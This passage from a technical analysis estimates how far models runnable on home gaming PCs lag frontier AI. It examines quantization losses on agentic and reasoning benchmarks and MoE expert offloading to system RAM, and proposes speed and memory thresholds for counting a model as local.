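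**Agentic tasks** combine long contexts with long reasoning, and the best recent data are for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the strongest models that fit on a gaming card. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) tested new low-bit files on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. Kim compared the results with those Unsloth had published for other files. The two testers used different agent programs, so the right baseline for each quantized file is the same tester's 16-bit result.

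| Tester | File | Bits per parameter | Tasks solved | Share of 16-bit result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim | original | 16 | 44 | 100% |
| Kim | NariQ | 3.0 | 47 | 107% |
| Kim | NariQ | 2.5 | 46 | 105% |
| Kim | NariQ | 2.0 | 33 | 75% |
| Unsloth | original | 16 | 45.7 | 100% |
| Unsloth | Unsloth | 4.16 | 41.0 | 90% |
| Unsloth | Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 93% |
| Unsloth | GSQ-RCO | 3.0 | 29.0 | 63% |

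At around 4 bits, the loss is between zero and a tenth of the tasks. Kim also cites a test in which NVIDIA's 4-bit version solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. At 3 bits, the loss depends heavily on who made the file. The GSQ-RCO file loses more than a third of the tasks, although it stays within a point of the original on AIME, where both score about 97%. A good score on a math contest therefore doesn't show that a file is safe to use for agent work.

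Kim's method, NariQ, differs mainly in that it tunes the rounding mostly on text the model itself wrote during coding sessions, while many low-bit methods use short pieces of web text. The result is impressive, but it covers only one model, and Kim tested his own files with one attempt per task.

Older models show the same pattern. On a test of tool use over several turns, Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B fell from 55.9% to 54.1% at 4 bits and to 47.3% at 3 bits. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 52.1% to 50.9% and then to 31.4%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 115 contest problems, three times each. A 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 13.9% to about 11% at 4 bits, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A 7-billion-parameter model solved almost as many problems after quantization, but the number it solved without running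 its code first fell from 17 at 16 bits to none with 4-bit AWQ.

### From points to months

The frontier gained about 28 points a year on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, so each point a local model loses to quantization adds 0.43 months to a trend-fit lag. If every local score fell by 2 points, the gap between the fitted lines on 5 August 2025 would widen from 13 points to 15, and the look-back lag would grow from 5.6 months to 6.4.

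Even a 2-point loss is probably too high an estimate. It is at the high end for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a model half that size doesn't need to be quantized to 4 bits. Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, fits on a 24 GB card at 8 bits and should keep its full score.

Quantization either leaves a threshold-crossing lag unchanged or makes it jump. EXAONE Deep 32B closed the gap at the 65% threshold on GPQA Diamond with a score of 66.1%. If its 4-bit copy lost 2 points, it would score 64.1% and fall below the threshold. Qwen3-32B, which scored 66.8% on 29 April 2025, would also fall below it with the same loss. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which arrived a day later with 68.9% and is small enough to run at 8 bits, would then close the gap, and the lag would grow from 3.4 months to 4.8. The other six lags wouldn't change, and the average of all seven would rise only from 6.7 months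 to 6.9.

A look-back lag can jump even further. A loss of 2 points would erase s1.1-32B's narrow lead over o1-mini, and local models' lag on s1.1-32B's release day would rise from 2.2 months to 5.0.

Converting lost points into months can give much larger numbers for agentic work. The 3-bit GSQ-RCO file solved 26% of DeepSWE tasks, while the original model solved 40%. If the frontier gains 60 points a year on such a test, that 14-point loss equals about three months of progress. At 30 points a year, it equals about six. The frontier's actual rate of gain on DeepSWE is unknown, but a badly made 3-bit file could plausibly add more to the lag than the choice between a 24 GB and a 32 GB card.

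### A larger model at 3 bits or a smaller one at 5

The owner of a graphics card can choose between more parameters and more bits per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits takes 14.4 GB. At 5.5 bits, which is what a 5-bit format usually takes with its scales included, the same memory holds 21 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues did not test 5-bit copies or a 21-billion-parameter model, so that score has to be estimated. Their 14- and 32-billion-parameter models average 71.9% and 74.5% at 16 bits. If scores rise evenly with each doubling in size, a 21-billion-parameter model would get about 73%. At 5 bits it should lose less than the 1 to 2 points these models lose at 4 bits, so it would score 71 to 73%. The larger model at 3 bits gets 69.7 to 71.3%, so the smaller model at 5 bits probably scores a point or two higher.

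Very small models still perform poorly for the memory they use, at any precision. On the programming test, two 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits beat a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits by about 17 points while using similar memory.

Better quantization would favor larger models. If Kim's result holds for other models, 3.0 bits per parameter are enough. The largest model that fits with a short context would then grow from 41 to 59 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and from 56 to 81 billion on an RTX 5090. By the densing law, that increase is equivalent to 1.8 months of progress on either card, provided someone releases a good model in the new size range.

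### Scoring the file that fits

The remedy is to test the exact file a home user would load, in the same program and at a context length that fits on the user's graphics card. Artificial Analysis already runs a similar test on hosting firms' versions of models. It gives each version the same tool-use tasks, hard questions and long documents as the reference copy, repeats them 3 to 10 times, and reports the score as a percentage of the reference score, with a 95% confidence interval. The same procedure would work for downloadable 4-bit files.

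Time limits home testing more than money does. If Qwen3.8-27B writes 20,000 tokens for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, an RTX 5090 would need at least nine hours to answer them one at a time. One run can't reliably detect a 2-point loss. If single runs vary by about 2.5 points, sixteen runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.9 points. The sixteen runs of the 4-bit file alone would take about six days.

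## Counting mixture-of-experts models that spill into ordinary memory

All the size limits so far require a model's weights to fit entirely in VRAM. Epoch AI adopted this rule in its August 2025 analysis and acknowledged that it is biased against MoE models. A gaming PC also has ordinary memory (RAM), often 32 or 64 GB. With a technique called expert offloading, an MoE model can keep most of its weights in RAM and still run at a usable speed. Counting such models can shorten the lag by seven months or not at all, depending on the minimum speed required for a model to count as local.

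### Splitting the model

In each layer of an MoE model, every token uses the same attention weights but only a few of the experts. The attention weights and any other shared parts therefore go on the graphics card, along with as many experts as still fit, and the remaining experts go in RAM. For each new token, the computer then repeats these steps in every layer:

1. The GPU runs the attention part.

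2. A small network called the router, also on the GPU, scores the experts and picks the best few. In GLM-4.5-Air, it picks 8 of 128.

3. The GPU runs the chosen experts that it holds. For the others, it sends the token's current values to the computer's main processor (the CPU).

4. The CPU runs those experts with the weights in RAM and sends back the results.

5. The GPU adds up all the results, weighted by the router's scores, and moves on to the next layer.

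The older method copies each missing expert to the card and runs it there. *Fiddler* (2024) explains why this is slow. An expert in the model Mixtral 8x7B consists of three tables of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176 million numbers, while the values for one token are 4,096 numbers. Copying the expert therefore moves 43,000 times as much data as copying the token's values.

*RapidMoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying eight experts takes 12.3 milliseconds per layer in the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Writing ten tokens a second allows only 1.64 milliseconds per layer. A computer that copied all eight experts at every layer would write little more than one token a second.

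### Total parameters decide what fits, active parameters how fast it runs

The whole model has to be stored, so whether it fits depends on its total number of parameters. Unsloth's *gpt-oss* guide gives the rule of thumb that VRAM and RAM together should at least match the size of the model. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and uses 22 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 127 GB, so it needs a PC with about 128 GB of RAM.

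The active parameters set the speed, because the computer has to read them from memory for every token:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Osman compares two Qwen models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and the ordinary (dense) Qwen3.6-27B. The first has almost 15 times as many parameters but uses fewer per token. If both ran entirely from RAM at 80 GB/s, a typical speed for a desktop, the larger model could write up to 8.7 tokens a second and the smaller one up to 5.5. But the larger model needs 214 GB of memory, which few desktops have.

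With the shared parts on the card, the CPU reads only the chosen experts from RAM. Their size follows from three published facts about a model: its total parameters, its active parameters, and how many of its *E* experts it uses at a time, *k*. The total is the shared parameters plus all the experts, and the active count is the shared parameters plus a fraction *k*/*E* of the experts. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

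expert parameters read per token = (total − active) × *k* / (*E* − *k*)

Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. The 120 idle experts hold the 213 billion inactive parameters, so the model reads 213 × 8/120 = 14.2 billion expert parameters per token. The other 7.8 billion active parameters are shared and stay on the card. gpt-oss-120b, which uses 4 of 128 experts, reads about 3.7 billion expert parameters per token.

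The table gives the resulting speed limits in tokens per second, at 80 GB/s and 0.54 bytes per parameter. The limits exclude GPU time, which matters only for the fastest model.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Limit with everything in RAM | Limit with only the experts in RAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 49 | 144 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 5.1 | 29 | 40 |
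| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 6.7 | 10.4 |

Keeping some of the experts on the card as well raises the limit further. For gpt-oss-120b, the second column from the right is too optimistic. *Models*, a page describing one version of the file, lists the experts at 4 bits but the attention layers at 16, so moving the attention layers to RAM carries a larger penalty than the table reflects.

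Dense models gain much less from RAM. Llama 3.1 70B has fewer parameters than gpt-oss-120b, but with a 24 GB card, about 16 GB of its weights would be in RAM, and the computer would have to read all of them for every token. That limits the model to 5 tokens a second.

### Measured speeds

Home users have published several measurements for gpt-oss-120b, most of them informal:

| Machine | Tokens written per second | Source |
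| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB), 64 GB of RAM, whole layers in RAM | 0.9 | Hardware Corner's *GPT-OSS 120B* |
| RTX 4080 (16 GB), 78% of the model on the CPU | 12.5 | *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* |
| Mini-PC with 96 GB of shared memory | 13.0 to 14.5 | *Will the AI Max+ 395 (128GB) be able to run gpt-oss-120b?* |
| RTX 3090, 64 GB of RAM, only experts in RAM | about 15 | a user quoted by klotz |
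| Framework Desktop (shared memory) | 33 | *Will the AI Max+ 395 (128GB) be able to run gpt-oss-120b?* |

The two RTX 3090 results seem to show that choosing what goes in RAM makes the model 17 times faster. That probably overstates the effect. The RTX 4080 did well without any special settings, so something else may have slowed the 0.9 run.

The user who got 15 tokens a second had DDR4-3200 memory. With the usual two channels, it can deliver 51 GB/s, which would limit the model to about 26 tokens a second if all the experts were in RAM. The graphics card held some of them, which raises the limit, so the machine reached at most about 60% of it. AI-Radar's estimate is more pessimistic. It puts the realistic bandwidth of two-channel DDR5 at 35 GB/s, less than half its theoretical speed.

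These two figures give rough speed estimates for Qwen3-235B-A22B of 6 tokens a second at 60% of its limit and 4.6 at 35 GB/s.

The same model can also run at very different speeds on similar hardware. u/marlang got 79 tokens a second from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a 16 GB card by keeping as many experts on the card as possible (*RTX 5070 Ti + 9800X3D running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 79 t/s*). A user in *Has anyone tested performance of deepseek v4 flash on AmpereOne* (2026) got only 5 to 6 tokens a second from Qwen3.6 35B with an RTX 5070. At 4 bits, this model fits on a 24 GB card and doesn't need offloading.

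### Reading the prompt

A model must process the prompt before it can answer, and offloading can slow this step even more than it slows writing the answer. The computer processes many prompt tokens at once, and each may need different experts. A long prompt therefore uses nearly all the experts, and the CPU must do the calculations for every token sent to them. Lv, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment*, note that CPUs commonly have less than a tenth of a GPU's computing speed for this work.

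In tests with GLM-4.5-Air, KTransformers, a program that splits MoE models between CPU and GPU, read only 24 to 42 prompt tokens a second, depending on the method and on how many experts the GPU held. The tests used a server with a 48 GB card, 16-bit precision and 16 simultaneous requests, so a home user's speed could be quite different. The RTX 3090 user reports about 50 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b.

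The RTX 4080 test gives a reading speed of 970 tokens a second, but this is almost certainly not the speed for new text. Processing the prompt's 75 tokens would require most of the experts. Loading those from RAM takes several tenths of a second, but the test recorded 0.08 seconds. The software had probably processed the same prompt before and kept the result.

Slow reading matters most for agents. The median context in the DeepSWE tasks is 92,000 tokens, which takes 31 minutes to read at 50 tokens a second, even if the software reads each token only once.

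Better software could make reading prompts much faster. Copying an expert to the card is worthwhile if hundreds of tokens will use it, but not for a single token. The full gpt-oss-120b file is 63 GB, and the connection to the card (PCIe 4.0) can carry 32 GB/s, so copying the file takes about two seconds. If the computer copied it once for every 2,048 prompt tokens, it could read up to about 1,000 tokens a second, and 92,000 tokens would take about a minute and a half. Lv and colleagues' system, Apex, copies only the experts with the most tokens waiting, and reads prompts 31% faster on average than the best earlier method they tested.

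### The effect on the lag

Epoch AI's May 2026 capability scores (ECI) include an MoE model that needs offloading and a later, smaller one that doesn't. The table below shows when models passed a score of 144.5:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Confidence interval | Months after Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 25 March 2025 | 145.1 | 142.0 to 152.3 | – |
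| o3 (closed) | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 25 February 2026 | 144.9 | 141.0 to 151.4 | 11.1 |

The lag at this level is 4.0 months if a PC with 128 GB of RAM counts and 11.1 months if the model has to fit in VRAM. These figures count from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is only slightly above the threshold. Counting from o3 instead gives 3.3 and 10.3 months. The difference between the two lags is 7.1 months either way.

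One reason to treat this difference with caution is that all four confidence intervals include 144.5, so the order in which the models actually passed that level is uncertain.

Qwen 3.5 Flash is also a hosted service. Epoch AI labels it "hosted 35B-A3B", which suggests that it runs the same weights as the downloadable Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but the two might not score the same. In the September edition, the first model of this size that is clearly downloadable and scores above 144.5 is Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. It came out in April 2026, so using it instead would add 1.6 months to the VRAM-only lag.

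Finally, an earlier small model may have reached 144.5 without anyone noticing. None of the small models scored in the May table did, but the table has no scores for QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B or gpt-oss-20b. It seems unlikely that any of these reached it, since gpt-oss-20b later scored 136.8 and Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, scored only 142.4.

Epoch AI expected a smaller effect, writing in August 2025 that accepting slower or more heavily compressed models would probably reduce the lag "modestly". Seven months is a large reduction compared with a published lag of 6 to 12 months. But Epoch AI was describing an average over about two years, while the table shows a single level at which a strong MoE model of the right size happened to exist.

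Under the densing law, going from 40 to 235 billion parameters gains 8.9 months for dense models and should gain less for an MoE model. A gain of seven months is within that limit, but closer to it than one would expect from a model with only 22 billion active parameters.

### Where to draw the line

Without a minimum speed, almost every open-weight model would count as local, because software can also keep experts on an SSD, as *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes. Kimi K3 reads about 56 GB of weights per token, so a 7 GB/s SSD would limit it to one token every eight seconds. A 20,000-token answer would take almost two days. Counting that as local would make the local lag equal to the open-weight lag, and the local figure would no longer reflect how people use models at home.

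The simplest remedy is to require a minimum speed. The next table shows which of three MoE models meet each minimum on a gaming PC, and the resulting lag at two ECI levels. The frontier reached an ECI of 140.5 with o1's release in December 2024.

| Minimum tokens per second | Qwen3-235B-A22B (about 5 to 6) | gpt-oss-120b (12 to 15) | 35B-A3B models (79 or more) | Lag at 140.5 | Lag at 144.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
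| 5 | borderline | yes | yes | 7.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | 8.0 months | 11.1 months |
| 20 | no | no | yes | 14.7 months | 11.1 months |

The lags in the first row assume that Qwen3-235B-A22B just qualifies. The third row gives the same lags as Epoch AI's VRAM-only rule. Its 14.7-month lag may be too long, because one of the small models without a score could have passed 140.5 earlier. gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, with an interval from 135.3 to 148.0, so its place in the 140.5 column is also uncertain.

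Raising the minimum from 5 to 10 adds 7.1 months to the measured lag at one level and less than half a month at the other. A small change in the rule changes the lag much only when it excludes the model that closed the gap.

People who use these models disagree about what is fast enough. The RTX 5070 owner calls 5 to 6 tokens a second good enough for background tasks, while Wang and colleagues use 10 as an example of a target for interactive use. Even at 10 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes 33 minutes.

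**A memory limit** is easier to check because it needs only the file size. With 64 GB of RAM and a 24 or 32 GB card, gpt-oss-120b fits but Qwen3-235B-A22B doesn't. The RTX 3090 user's setup almost filled both its RAM and its graphics memory. Since 128 GB of RAM has become expensive, 64 GB also seems closer to what people mean by a gaming PC. But a memory limit alone would admit Llama 3.1 70B, even though it runs at under 5 tokens a second.

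**A time limit per task** comes closest to what a user cares about:

time = prompt tokens / reading speed + written tokens / writing speed

Suppose an agent reads 92,000 tokens and writes 20,000. At the RTX 3090 user's speeds, gpt-oss-120b would need 31 minutes to read and 22 to write, so it would finish within an hour. Qwen3-235B-A22B would need about 56 minutes for the writing alone. A time limit also penalises models that write far more than necessary, which a minimum speed does not. But applying a time limit requires reading speeds for long prompts, which few people publish for home computers, and the estimate for gpt-oss-120b could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

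For now, a minimum of 10 tokens a second with at most 64 GB of RAM seems the best choice. Each of the three MoE models either meets both limits or fails both, and none runs at close to 10 tokens a second. With a minimum of 5, the result for Qwen3-235B-A22B would depend on an uncertain estimate. With a minimum of 20, whether gpt-oss-120b qualifies could depend on the RAM, because faster RAM could raise its speed from 15 tokens a second to about 23.

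New software may change which models meet any such cutoff. *RapidMoE* reports generating text up to 3.5 times as fast as earlier offloading systems. Its software keeps a low-precision copy of every expert on the GPU and uses the CPU to correct only the most important ones. At 2 bits, the copy of Qwen3-235B-A22B would take about 59 GB, too much for one gaming card, and someone would have to retest the model at the lower precision. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) spreads the experts over a CPU and several GPUs, which would suit a PC with two cards.

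A model that becomes fast enough only through new software should count from the day that software came out. If someone makes Qwen3-235B-A22B run at 10 tokens a second in 2027, the lag at 144.5 will still be 11.1 months, because a 35-billion-parameter model reached that level first.
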